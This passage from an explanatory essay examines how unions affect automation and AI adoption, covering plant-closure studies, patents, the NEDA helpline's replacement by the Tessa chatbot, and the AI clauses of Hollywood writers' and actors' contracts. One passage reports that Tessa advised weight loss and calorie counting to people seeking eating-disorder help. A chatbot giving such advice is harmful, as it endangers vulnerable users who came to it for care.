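Wang and Young tried to avoid both problems. They matched about 27,000 elections from 1981 to 2005 to census records and, for much of the analysis, used only the 19,000 in which the union got between 20 and 80 percent of the vote. They then compared how workplaces changed after union wins and after losses. The comparison is valid only if the workplaces would otherwise have developed alike. For up to ten years before the vote, workplaces where the union won had grown at similar rates to those of similar size and industry where it lost. Where the union lost, workplaces that gave it 30 to 40 percent of the vote fared much like those that gave it 40 to 50 percent, so greater support for a union does not seem to have predicted later trouble.

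Five years after a union win, a workplace was 4 percentage points less likely to still be open, compared with a normal survival rate of 82 percent. Employment also fell, mostly because of the closures. The effects were small in services and larger in manufacturing, where the study examined possible causes.

| Manufacturing plants, ten years after a union win | Change in chance of survival |
|---|---|
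| All plants | −8 points |
| Firm has other sites | −12 points |
| Firm has only this site | −3 points |
| Longest wait for the election | −14 points |
| Shortest wait for the election | −5 points |

Firms with several sites seem to have moved production away from newly unionized plants. After a union won a vote at one plant, the firm's other plants in the same industry grew faster than they did at firms where the union had lost. This difference was no longer clear after five years.

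The waiting times matter because employers who oppose a union often try to delay the vote. Survival also fell more at firms that had no other unionized plants. Earlier research had found little sign that these elections raised wages much or lowered productivity. Wang and Young found no larger effect at less productive plants, which should have closed first if the union's costs were the reason. Some owners may have disliked dealing with a union. That would be better evidence than Noble had that employers pay for control, but the study can't rule out that the employers who fought hardest correctly expected the most trouble.

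In 2009 Boeing chose to expand production of its 787 airliner in South Carolina instead of at its unionized plant in Washington State. Its chief executive gave strikes as the reason, saying the company could not afford them "happening every three to four years." By 2021 Boeing had moved all 787 production to South Carolina.

A firm with more than one plant can move work instead of automating it. In the earlier example, the firm replaces a $58,000 union worker with a $56,000 machine. If it also has a non-union plant where the same worker would cost $50,000, it will move the job instead, as long as the move costs less than $6,000 a year per worker. Single-site firms don't have this option, so they may be the most likely to automate after a union win, but Wang and Young did not measure automation.

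### Fewer patents and more labor-saving ones

Bradley and colleagues counted product patents, which cover new things to sell, together with process patents, which cover new ways of making them, including ways that need fewer people. The total could therefore have fallen even if patents for replacing workers rose.

Suppose a firm has 80 product patents and 20 process patents, and a union win cuts product patents by 14 percent, to 69, but raises process patents by 10 percent, to 22. The total would fall from 100 to 91, about the same decline as in the study, but would not show the firm's shift toward saving labor.

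Employers responded similarly when firing workers became more expensive. Between 1973 and 1995, courts in some states began to hold employers liable for dismissing people in bad faith. Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2022), in *Shielding firm value*, used the text of patents to distinguish process patents from other patents. UBC Sauder's *Employee protections can lead companies to innovate — and shed jobs* (2022) reports that process patents rose by 6.1 to 13.4 percent after a state adopted the rule, with no measurable change in other patents. The effect was stronger in industries where labor was a large share of costs. The most inventive firms also bought more equipment and employed fewer people.

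Other economists had already found that these court rulings increased patenting, which they attributed to employees trying harder when their jobs are secure. If so, we would expect more patents of every kind, but only process patents rose, which fits labor saving better.

Dismissal law makes each worker costlier to remove, but unlike a union, it gives nobody the power to stop production or bargain over the return on a new machine. The nearest evidence on unions comes from Italy. *Are Unions Detrimental to Innovation?* (2021) combined a theoretical model with data from a large sample of firms there. In the model, unions can raise process innovation if they also give workers a moderately effective way to suggest improvements, and the Italian data supported its predictions. American union wins, then, plausibly led to fewer patents but a larger share of labor-saving ones, much as total investment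 fell and robot purchases rose in the same industries in Presidente's comparison of countries. Nobody can tell from the current American count whether this happened, but it would be fairly easy to check.

### Unions, bad publicity and AI spending

Unionized firms also seem to be slower to invest in AI. In *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, Park, Lee and colleagues followed publicly traded American firms over several years and found that unionization was associated with more cautious AI investment, especially where employees felt their jobs were insecure and where AI could disrupt more of the firm's operations.

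*From Resistance to Collaboration*, an earlier version of the paper, said that unionization "constrains" AI investment. The newer version's weaker wording is justified because the comparison does not rely on close votes. The researchers also measure AI investment through the people a firm employs. That was a sensible way to find companies building their own systems, but it would probably miss a firm that only pays for a language model subscription, which is now the easiest way to automate office work.

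They also found that AI investment was more strongly associated with market value at unionized firms, especially where labor relations were good and employees were involved in decisions. They attribute this to unions making firms think harder and use AI better. Selection is a simpler possibility. If a union's objections stop the weakest projects, the remaining ones will look better on average even if the union does nothing to improve them. Shareholders would gain in either case, but only in the first would unions be making the technology work better.

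Labor trouble without a union may have the opposite effect. In *Forced to Change?*, Boshuo Li, Nina Huang and Wei Shi found that American firms invested more in AI after the media exposed labor problems such as discrimination or unpaid wages. The firms did not spend more on other information technology, which makes it less likely that large, closely watched companies were simply spending more on everything. The firms later used less labor, and the investment seemed to be aimed at highly skilled work. In the University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025), Shi explained that firms first fix the exposed problem, find that expensive, and then look for ways to need fewer employees.

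Huang's example of Uber is weak. She said that legal battles over its drivers' status, and their attempts to unionize, led the company to speed up its work on self-driving cars. But Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, while those battles were still going on.

A scandal and a union give a firm similar reasons to want fewer workers, but only a union can make the firm negotiate first. That could explain why AI investment rises after a scandal and slows after workers unionize. This is a guess, because the two studies use different events and comparisons.

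### The helpline and the chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a charity, ran a helpline with about half a dozen paid staff and between 90 and 165 volunteers. The NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023) records that the staff asked for a union election on January 4, 2023, voted 4–0 in favor on March 17, and had the result certified on March 27. On March 31, NEDA told them it was closing the helpline and laying them off, and that a chatbot called Tessa would take over around June 1.

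Abbie Harper, one of the helpline workers, described what happened in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). In a passage that Vice quoted, she wrote that the staff had not even asked for more money.

NEDA told NPR that the union had nothing to do with its decision to phase out the human helpline. In NPR's report, which WHYY carried as *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, managers said that calls and messages had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and that many came from people in crisis whom volunteers were not trained to help. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days. NEDA also feared lawsuits, and its insurance premiums were rising.

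These problems were real and predated the union. So did the chatbot, whose development NEDA had funded in 2018 and which had been running since February 2022, so the vote did not lead to its invention. The four-day gap still looks bad for the employer, though a charity that had been considering closure for months might also have hurried to act before bargaining began. In that case the union would have affected only the timing of the decision, but acting sooner for that reason might still be illegal.

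The union filed a charge with the NLRB on April 3, alleging unlawful layoffs and a refusal to bargain. It withdrew the charge on May 31, according to the NLRB's *NEDA* (2023). The reason is not in the record, though it may have settled or expected to lose, and no judge ruled on NEDA's motive.

This was probably not automation. Tessa used prewritten replies, not a language model, to lead users through a fixed course on body image. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist whose team designed it, said it could not offer the "listening ear" that the helpline had. The staff lost their jobs, but no machine took over their main task. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA removed Tessa after it recommended weight loss and calorie counting to people seeking help for eating disorders.

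### Automating a striker's job

At the *New York Times*, the seller of the technology approached the employer. Software engineers and other technology staff went on strike on November 4, 2024, the day before the presidential election. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, publicly told the publisher that his company was on standby to help keep the paper's election coverage available. After critics accused him of strikebreaking, he said he had meant to offer technical support on a day of heavy traffic, not to replace journalists or engineers with AI.

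The critics had a point, because keeping the site running on such a day was the strikers' job, but the clarified offer was closer to lending the paper substitute engineers than to automation. There is no sign that the *Times* accepted the offer, and only weeks earlier it had demanded that Perplexity stop using its articles. The strike ended after about a week. The episode is interesting mainly because the AI company approached the employer. In the 1820s, the Manchester mill owners had to persuade Richard Roberts to work on their problem, whereas an AI company with a finished product can offer it to any employer on the first morning of a strike.

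American law does not settle what would happen if an employer accepted such an offer and kept the system afterward, a problem that Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, sets out on the blog OnLabor. An employer may never permanently replace workers who strike over its unfair labor practices. If workers strike over pay or conditions, the Supreme Court's 1938 *Mackay* decision lets the employer hire other people permanently, as long as it does not single out union activists when deciding whom to take back.

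In *Fleetwood Trailer* (1967), the Supreme Court held that an employer who refuses to take strikers back must have "legitimate and substantial business justifications". It mentioned in passing that eliminating a job to improve efficiency might count, and some lower courts have since allowed employers to drop strikers' jobs that were no longer economical. But a federal appeals court treated one employer's secret hiring of permanent replacements as a sign that it meant to break the union. None of these cases involved a machine or program that took over a striker's job.

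Gantt proposes that the law should presume retaliation when an employer permanently automates a job during a strike over pay or conditions. The employer could then try to prove a business reason. But a strike can itself be a business reason. An employer that used to ignore the risk of a stoppage, which came to $8,000 a year in the earlier example, has learned that each worker costs more than it thought. It can truthfully say that it is automating both to save money and because its workers struck. Gantt would make such an employer show how the strike raised its costs and why automation makes more sense than it did before.

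That seems a reasonable test for a dispute that has already begun, but it would also affect what employers do beforehand. By Gantt's account, an employer could rebut the presumption by proving that much of the automation came before the strike. An employer that expects a strike would then have good reason to install the system before it begins.

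## What Hollywood's writers and actors won on AI

Workers can bargain over automation before it is introduced, just as employers can automate before a strike. Hollywood's writers and actors did so in 2023, when the studios were still making little use of AI. Their contracts now determine part of what it costs a studio to replace them with it.

### Who bargains, and what the 2023 strikes were about

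Screenwriters bargain through the Writers Guild of America (WGA), and film and television performers through SAG-AFTRA. Both unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming services. Their contracts set minimum terms, usually for three years, and successful writers and actors negotiate better terms for themselves.

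The writers struck on May 2, 2023, and returned to work on September 27, after 148 days. The actors struck from July 14 until November 9, a total of 118 days by SAG-AFTRA's count.

Both strikes were largely about streaming. Writers and actors earn residuals, further payments when a film or episode is reused, but on streaming services these did not grow with the audience. Writers also wanted a minimum staff for each series. WGA (2023) compared its demands with the studios' last offer before the strike and with the final contract.

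| | Writers' demand | Studios' offer, May 1 | Contract, September 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers on an eight-episode series | 7 | No offer | 5 |
| Extra pay for popular streaming shows | A residual based on viewing | No offer | A 50% bonus if a fifth of domestic subscribers watch within 90 days |
| AI | No AI writing or source material, and no training on members' scripts | Annual meetings about technology | AI text cannot reduce a writer's minimum pay or credit; training left open |
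| Union's estimate of the yearly value | $429 million | $86 million | $233 million |

The union estimated that the studios moved a little under halfway toward its demands. The strike began five months after the release of ChatGPT, and Fortune (2023) reported that the studios thought it was too early to negotiate over AI and preferred to wait until 2026.

The studios offered the actors more. According to *U.S. Film Industry Limits AI*, they informally proposed using AI likenesses with the actor's consent, and the union replied that lesser-known performers might feel pressured to agree. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever, which the AMPTP denied.

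### What a studio must pay for an AI draft

Article 72 of the writers' contract, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), sets the terms for AI. Under the article, AI is not a writer, so the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that earn writers pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer AI text to work from must disclose that it came from AI. The studio can't require a writer to use an AI writing program. A writer who wants to use one needs the studio's consent, and the result then counts as the writer's own work.

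The definition matters because a writer usually earns less for rewriting a draft than for writing a script from scratch. Without Article 72, a studio could generate a bad screenplay for a few dollars and hire a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate.

Suppose a streaming service plans a film with a budget of more than $30 million. A chatbot produces the story, and the service hires a writer to turn it into a script. The union's table lists a minimum of $100,000 for a story and script on such a film, and the service owes the full amount even though it supplied the story. The AI story doesn't count as source material, so it can't reduce the writer's credit. That protects the writer's residuals, which come to $216,000 over three years on the largest services. If the service later hires a second writer to revise the script, it can pay the ordinary rewrite minimum, because the second writer is revising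 a person's work.

The AI draft therefore saves the service nothing in minimum pay. It might still save money on a writer who earns far more than the minimum. A writer who would ask $500,000 for an original script might accept $350,000 to improve an existing one, and Article 72 does not prevent the lower fee.

Article 72 also doesn't expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI script without hiring a writer. The union had demanded a rule that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", and its summary of the deal uses the same words, but the contract only excludes AI text from the definition of literary material. Copyright is probably the stronger deterrent, because American law protects only what a human author wrote, so the studio might own very little of its script.

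A writer who uses AI could also do the work of two. The minimum staffing rule for a series limits this more than Article 72 does, because a studio must hire five writers for a season of 7 to 12 episodes however fast they work. But the rule does not apply if one writer writes every episode, and a good AI writing program would make that easier.

The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on union members' scripts. The union kept the right to argue that such training is illegal, and the studios could dispute that. Fortune noted that nothing in the contract stopped a studio from training a system on scripts it owned.

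### Replicas and synthetic performers

The actors' contract has very different rules for digital replicas, which copy a real performer's voice or likeness, and synthetic performers. A synthetic performer looks like a person but resembles nobody recognizable, and no human provides its voice.

A studio needs the performer's consent to make or use a digital replica, except for minor changes. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, the studio must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use in a clause that the performer signs or initials separately. If the studio uses the replica in the film it was made for, it must estimate how many days the performer would have worked in person and pay for those days at the performer's daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, plus any residuals.

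Suppose an actor earns $1,500 a day for a part that would take seven days to film. The studio films her for four days, scans her on a fifth, and generates the rest of her scenes.

| | With a replica | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | 4 days, $6,000 | 7 days, $10,500 |
| Scan | 1 day, $1,500 | None |
| Generated scenes | 3 days, $4,500 | None |
| Total | $12,000 | $10,500 |

The replica costs the studio $1,500 more in pay, so it is worth using only if it saves on something else, such as travel or a crew. The studio would owe nothing extra for the generated scenes if the actor's original fee already covered those days. To use the replica in another film, the studio needs new consent and must negotiate the pay, which can be as low as the union's daily minimum.

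Consent is a weaker protection than it seems. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica, and that some producers had already made scanning a condition of the job, though less openly. A star can refuse and keep the part, but an actor hired for two days probably can't. The union had raised this same objection to the studios' first offer.

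Background actors got a firmer guarantee. The contract requires studios to hire a minimum number of them, and studios can't count digital replicas toward that number.

For synthetic performers, the 2023 contract required the studio only to notify the union and bargain over pay or other terms. It set no minimum payment. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) listed this as a key area the deal had not addressed.

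### The video game strike and the voice in Fortnite

Video game companies bargain with SAG-AFTRA separately. Performers struck a group of them, including Activision and Electronic Arts, from July 26, 2024, to June 11, 2025, more than twice as long as either Hollywood strike. The companies said the two sides had already agreed on 24 of 25 proposals. AI was the main obstacle, particularly whether the protections would cover every performer whose recorded movements animate a character.

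The settlement required consent and disclosure for replicas. It also let performers suspend their consent during a strike, so companies could not generate new material from their replicas. Members approved it in July 2025 with about 95 percent in favor.

In May 2025, shortly before the strike ended, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to Fortnite who could talk with players. The character spoke in an AI copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. His family had agreed to it. On May 19, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, an Epic company, alleging that it had replaced union members' work without giving notice or bargaining. The union did not dispute the family's right to license the voice.

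Whether this was automation depends on the task. Other actors had imitated Jones's Vader in earlier games, so using AI for recorded lines would replace work that people did. But no actor could improvise separate conversations with millions of players, so using AI for those didn't replace anyone's work.

### What changed in 2026

The writers and actors both agreed to four-year contracts in 2026. The writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favor in April, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. The actors finished voting on June 4, with 91.42 percent in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

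Both contracts kept the 2023 protections. The additions below come from the contract text in WGA (2026) and from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling scripts or performances to train AI | No duty to notify the union | Studio must notify the union of certain licenses and discuss them on request |
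| Replica made from existing footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same rules as a scanned replica |
| Replica that the studio did not create itself | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals |
| Replica used to dub a film into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No explicit ban | Banned if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
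| Synthetic performer | Notice and bargaining | Must also add "significant additional value"; union can seek damages |

The rule on training is narrow. A studio has to notify the union only if an unaffiliated company pays to license its material and uses that material to train a publicly available AI system. The clause does not require notice from a studio that trains its own private system. Even when the rule applies, the union gets a meeting but no guaranteed share of the licensing fee. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary of the writers' deal "fairly light" on AI.

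The strike clause may matter more for whether conflict leads to automation. Without it, a studio could have stockpiled replicas and kept working through the next actors' strike. Under the clause, studios generally can't use the replicas while the actors are on strike, so having them doesn't reduce the cost of a stoppage. The clause does not mention synthetic performers, though, and these aren't replicas of a real person who could strike.

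SAG-AFTRA had wanted a stronger rule for synthetics. Under its expected proposal, a producer who used one would pay the union whatever a human would have earned in the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character whose creators promote her as an actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites studio sources who said the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The studios had given much the same reason for not discussing AI in 2023.

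The studios instead agreed that they did not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it added significant value over both an actor and an actor's replica. The two sides did not define "significant additional value". If they can't agree about a particular role, an arbitrator may have to decide.

### Why nobody struck in 2026

AI had become far more capable since 2023, yet negotiations were calm. One reason was money for health insurance. The WGA expects the contract to bring its health fund at least $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The fund was in trouble partly because the industry had shrunk, leaving writers with fewer jobs.

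The contraction probably made a strike less attractive too. As Hicks noted, unions are strongest in good times, and 2026 was not a good year for writers. Most of their minimums rose 1.5 percent in the first year, compared with 5 percent in 2023. The actors got 3 percent, compared with 7 percent in 2023.

The studios also wanted to avoid another stoppage. They asked the writers for a five-year contract and settled for four, and SAG-AFTRA says it accepted the extra year only once the employers made it worthwhile. The actors' talks began on February 9, nearly five months before their contract expired, and ended on May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The unions may therefore have gained some of the benefit of a strike without striking again, because the 2023 strikes were still remembered, though nobody can separate that from the effects of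 the early start or the weak job market.

The large majorities don't indicate much enthusiasm. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) put the actors' turnout at about 19 percent, so roughly 17 percent of eligible members voted for the deal, compared with about 30 percent in 2023 (calculated from SAG-AFTRA, 2023). About half as many writers voted yes as in 2023. Members have less reason to vote when they don't expect a strike, but the figures hardly suggest that most members thought their AI problem was solved.

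In October the union's members also approved four-year contracts for television animation with added AI protections. The vote was 94.5 percent in favor (Ray 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

Four years is a long time to fix terms for AI. If the technology improves quickly, the unions can't strike for better terms until 2030, but the studios also can't demand cheaper digital replicas just when replicas have become most useful.

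### Whether replacing people still saves money

The unions' argument is strongest for AI drafts and replicas, because the studio has to pay the worker's minimum on top of the cost of the software, however cheap the software becomes.

Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that a company that wants to use synthetic performers can't be sure how an arbitrator will rule, and that this uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". He expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule.

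How much the contract deters studios from replacing actors with synthetics depends on the damages. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic costs $5,000, and the studio thinks it has an even chance of losing in arbitration. If the damages equaled the actor's pay, the synthetic's expected cost would be $5,000 plus half of $50,000, or $30,000, which is still $20,000 less than the actor. Damages would have to exceed $90,000 to make the actor cheaper. The contract allows damages above the actor's pay but doesn't set an amount, and no one will know what arbitrators consider reasonable until they have decided damages in a few cases.

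The Tilly Tax would have been much simpler. The synthetic performer would have cost $55,000 with certainty, more than the actor. The tax resembles the container royalty that East Coast dockworkers won in 1960, but it would have risen with actors' pay, whereas inflation eroded the royalty's value.

Critics thought the actors had conceded too much even on replicas. The World Socialist Web Site (2023) urged members to reject the 2023 deal because it "opens the door" to replacing actors with replicas. That criticism seems too strong for a film where the studio must pay for every day of work it generates with a replica, but fairer when an actor has to accept a scan to get the job.

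The contracts also barely affect some work. Producers can add visual effects, clean up sound and make many other changes after filming without a performer's consent. Neither contract covers effects artists, many of whom have no union. If a studio uses AI to generate an explosion that artists would have made by hand, it owes the writers and actors nothing, and the artists have no equivalent of Article 72 to protect their pay. So the terms that make it unprofitable to replace a screenwriter may make effects work a more attractive place to save money.

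The 2026 contract also leaves a gap for small productions. Pay is negotiable on micro-dramas, the very short serials made for phones, when an AMPTP member produces them. If the studios begin making them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask to discuss terms. If those talks fail, it can publish advice for performers negotiating on their own.

Many small producers have never signed a union contract. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for them, so a producer who wants professional actors is normally under pressure to sign, but one with an entirely synthetic cast doesn't need those actors.

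## What the studios spent on AI after the strikes

The 2023 contracts kept studios from using AI to cut writers' minimum pay but left them largely free to use it on effects. After losing months of production to the strikes, studios might have spent more on AI to replace writers and actors, or the contracts might have steered that money toward work those unions don't cover. The studios might also have bought the same tools if there had been no strikes.

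The table lists the main steps that studios and their suppliers have made public.

| | Step | Task | Work of writers or actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ben Affleck founds InterPositive | Lighting, backgrounds, missing shots | No |
| December 2022 | Industrial Light & Magic promotes AI for effects | Swapping faces | Partly, since it uses an actor's likeness |
| January 2023 | Netflix announces an anime short | Backgrounds | No |
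| May 2023 | Writers' strike begins | | |
| July 2023 | Netflix, Disney and Sony advertise AI jobs | Various | Unclear |
| September 2024 | Lionsgate signs with Runway | Storyboards, then effects | No |
| July 2025 | Netflix reveals AI effects in *El Eternauta* | A collapsing building | No |
| December 2025 | Disney agrees to invest in OpenAI | Fans' videos of its characters | No, since the deal excluded actors' faces and voices |
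| February 2026 | Amazon announces a test of its own tools | Keeping characters consistent between shots | Possibly |
| March 2026 | Netflix buys InterPositive | Lighting, backgrounds, missing shots | No |
| March 2026 | Peacock has an avatar of the host Andy Cohen | Suggesting shows in its app | Partly |
| June 2026 | A24 signs with Google | Unclear | Unclear |

Where the purpose is known, none of these steps was for writing scripts, and none openly replaced an actor in a film. (A "no" in the last column doesn't mean that the workers had no union. Many Hollywood storyboard artists belong to other unions, which did not strike in 2023.)

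### Netflix and the anime labor shortage

Netflix Japan announced its short film *The Dog & The Boy* three months before the writers struck. The company had used image-generating software for the backgrounds as an experiment to help an anime industry that "has a labor shortage", Gordon (2023) reported in *Netflix says it used A.I. to draw backgrounds in its latest anime*. The film's credits show that each background began as a hand-drawn layout, went through two rounds of AI generation, and ended with corrections by hand, according to Cartoon Brew's *Netflix Faces Backlash After Using AI Software To Create Backgrounds* (2023). They list the background artist as "AI (+Human)".

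Many artists said there was no real shortage and that Netflix wanted an excuse not to pay people properly. The president of WIT Studio, which developed the film, had called the shortage "a real crisis" the year before, and a single anime title can take around 200 animators. But Gordon also cites reports that illustrators could earn as little as $200 a month. Both sides could be right, because too few people may have been willing to draw for $200 a month, and better pay might have attracted more.

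The three-minute film was a small investment, but it is the clearest case of a studio giving labor scarcity as its reason for using AI, and Hollywood's unions played no part in it. The shortage continued after the film was made. Japan's studios released as many as 300 television titles in 2023, and DW still described a labor crunch when the first "AI-powered" anime, *Twins Hinahima*, came out.

Studios in Los Angeles could hardly have given the same reason, because they had plenty of people to choose from. Snow (2026) reported in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that by mid-2026, employment in film and video production there was 30 percent below its late-2022 peak.

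### What became of the Lionsgate and Disney deals

In September 2024 the film studio Lionsgate let the AI video company Runway train a model on its films. Lionsgate planned to use the model first for storyboards and later for effects such as explosions (Meyer, 2024, *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*). A Lionsgate executive said the model could save "millions and millions of dollars" (quoted in *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*).

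Lionsgate wanted much more from its deal with Runway than storyboards and explosions, which the writers' and actors' contracts don't cover. A year after the deal, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate's Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* described the ultimate goal as making shows and films with AI. The studio's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had boasted that he could turn one of its action franchises into an anime in three hours, which would have taken work from actors as well as animators.

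The plan ran into trouble because Lionsgate's library of some 20,000 titles was too small to train a model for such projects, according to two people familiar with the deal. One of them thought even Disney's library would be too small. It was also unclear whether Lionsgate needed permission from the actors in its old films. The studio said it was still pursuing AI for work before and after filming, using tools from several companies.

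Lionsgate ended up using AI for the less protected tasks partly because the more ambitious ones didn't work. Actors' rights may also have deterred it, but actors' control over their own faces comes from the law as well as from union contracts. A film made largely by AI might also have had weak copyright protection, which would worry a studio whatever its relations with the unions.

Disney's agreement with OpenAI had little to do with automation. In December 2025 Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and that users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would be able to make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters. These videos would not replace anything Disney pays people to make, at least at first, though Disney planned to show a selection on its streaming service. It also planned to give its employees ChatGPT, which might have automated some office work.

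The deal covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded actors' likenesses and voices. It included Darth Vader without his voice, whose use in Fortnite had led SAG-AFTRA to file a charge that May. Excluding likenesses and voices avoided a fight with the actors and spared Disney from negotiating with each of them separately.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that its partnership with Disney was winding down (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal*, 2026). The companies had never finalized the $1 billion agreement and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney's $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026). The $1 billion therefore shouldn't count as spending on AI after the strikes, though it was the largest figure in any of these announcements.

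### Tools for fixing footage

The largest known purchase was Netflix's acquisition of InterPositive, a 16-person company. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reported that Netflix paid less than $600 million in cash and would owe the rest only if the company met performance targets.

InterPositive's tools work on footage a production has already shot. A director can use them to relight a scene, replace its background, remove the rigging from a stunt, or recover a shot the crew missed. The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking startup* (2026) notes that the tools do not create synthetic actors or write scripts, but that they speed up work that employs large numbers of effects professionals. Recovering a missed shot might also save the studio a day of reshoots, including the actors' pay.

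The strikes probably didn't prompt the company's creation, since Affleck founded it in 2022, the year before either union struck. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, he says he started it after seeing how poorly early AI models served filmmakers, and that its models concentrate on filmmaking techniques "rather than performances". He also made the first approach to Netflix, in the autumn of 2025. He and Netflix had good reason to describe the tools as harmless when they did, because the actors were bargaining over a new contract and the writers were about to, but the founding date doesn't depend on their account.

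In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said AI tools had helped make a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires for *El Eternauta*, an Argentine series. TVBEurope's *Netflix leadership discusses TF1 deal* quotes him as saying the sequence took a tenth of the usual time. If the series could not have afforded the shot without AI, no effects artist lost work on it. A year later Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix had made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost.

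Amazon built its tools in-house. Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Speed Up TV, Film Production* (2026) describes a team under the executive Albert Cheng that was developing AI to cut costs and would let outside partners test it in March. One aim was to keep characters looking the same from shot to shot, according to The Decoder's *Amazon launches AI Studio to cut film and TV production costs*. This consistency could help animators or make it easier to generate scenes that would otherwise need an actor.

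### Whether the contracts steered the money

The contracts did give studios a reason to prefer these tools. Suppose a studio pays a writer the union minimum of $100,000 for a script and the same amount for a set of effects shots, and AI could do half the work on either. The studio could save up to $50,000 on the effects, less the cost of the software, but nothing on the script, because it would still owe the writer the minimum. A studio that could afford only one of the two AI projects would choose the effects.

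Money and effort were already going to the same kinds of AI work before the contracts existed. In December 2022 Rob Bredow of Industrial Light & Magic, Disney's effects company, told a conference that AI could cut parts of face-swapping from weeks to seconds. InterPositive already existed by then, and Netflix's anime backgrounds came out the following month. If the contracts had diverted spending, AI work before 2023 should have focused more on scripts and performances than later work did, but the public record shows no such shift. A handful of announcements can't rule out a diversion, since spending before 2023 was small and studios might otherwise have moved on to scripts and performances as the technology improved.

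Effects work also suited the technology of the time. A tool that relights a scene can be useful even if an artist has to correct the result, but viewers quickly notice when a face moves wrongly. In 2025, an AI expert told TheWrap that even models trained on far more video than Lionsgate owned struggled to keep lips in time with speech. Snow thinks Netflix bought InterPositive because AI was both useful and uncontroversial in effects work. The strikes may help explain why it was uncontroversial, but it would have been useful without them.

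The tools also do little to protect a studio against another strike. A studio that can relight footage quickly still has no new footage if the actors walk out. A studio preparing for another strike would have spent its money on synthetic performers or on generating scripts without writers, and no studio has publicly said it did.

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) explains that media companies say little about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. Both motives are strongest for scripts and performances. A studio that announces an AI screenplay could lose part of its claim to own the film, whereas announcing that it used AI to repair the lighting leads only to mild news coverage. The public record therefore probably understates the use of AI on protected work, perhaps by a lot.

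### Thirty job openings

In July 2023, with both unions on strike, Netflix, Disney and Sony were advertising for AI specialists, according to the Washington Examiner's *Entertainment companies looking to hire AI specialists during Hollywood strike* (2023). Netflix offered between $300,000 and $900,000 a year for one product manager job. According to *Hollywood Squares Off*, Disney formed a task force later that summer to study whether AI could cut production costs, though the group may have started work earlier.

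Strikers saw the hiring as a threat, and it could have been one. But large companies rarely create a senior job within weeks of deciding they need it, and ChatGPT had been out for only eight months. Companies in most industries were also hiring for AI that summer, without any strike.

At the end of June 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* counted almost 30 AI-related jobs among about 250 openings at the major studios, or roughly 12 percent. According to Bahamonde's summary of the count in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (2026), Disney, Netflix and Amazon wanted people to bring AI into effects, animation, sound and dubbing, while Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony focused more on marketing, distribution and audience research. One Netflix opening, quoted in Semafor's *Hollywood quietly incorporating AI despite public protest*, was for a "Manager, Generative Workflows".

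The 12 percent is a share of openings, so it rises when a studio stops hiring for other jobs. In a better year with 500 openings, the same 30 AI jobs would have been 6 percent. Without a matching count from early 2023, the figure also can't show how much AI hiring grew after the strikes.

The strikes can't explain why three of the seven studios were hiring mainly for production and four mainly for the business side, because all seven negotiate through the AMPTP and came out of the strikes with the same contracts. The strikes might still have made all seven a little more interested in AI.

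Dubbing is the only task on the list that is clearly actors' work, but much of it is done in other countries, where SAG-AFTRA's contract doesn't apply. The 2026 contract will require an actor's consent before a studio uses a replica to dub a film shot after June 2027, so studios that want AI dubbing have some reason to set it up before then.

### Debt and lost television revenue

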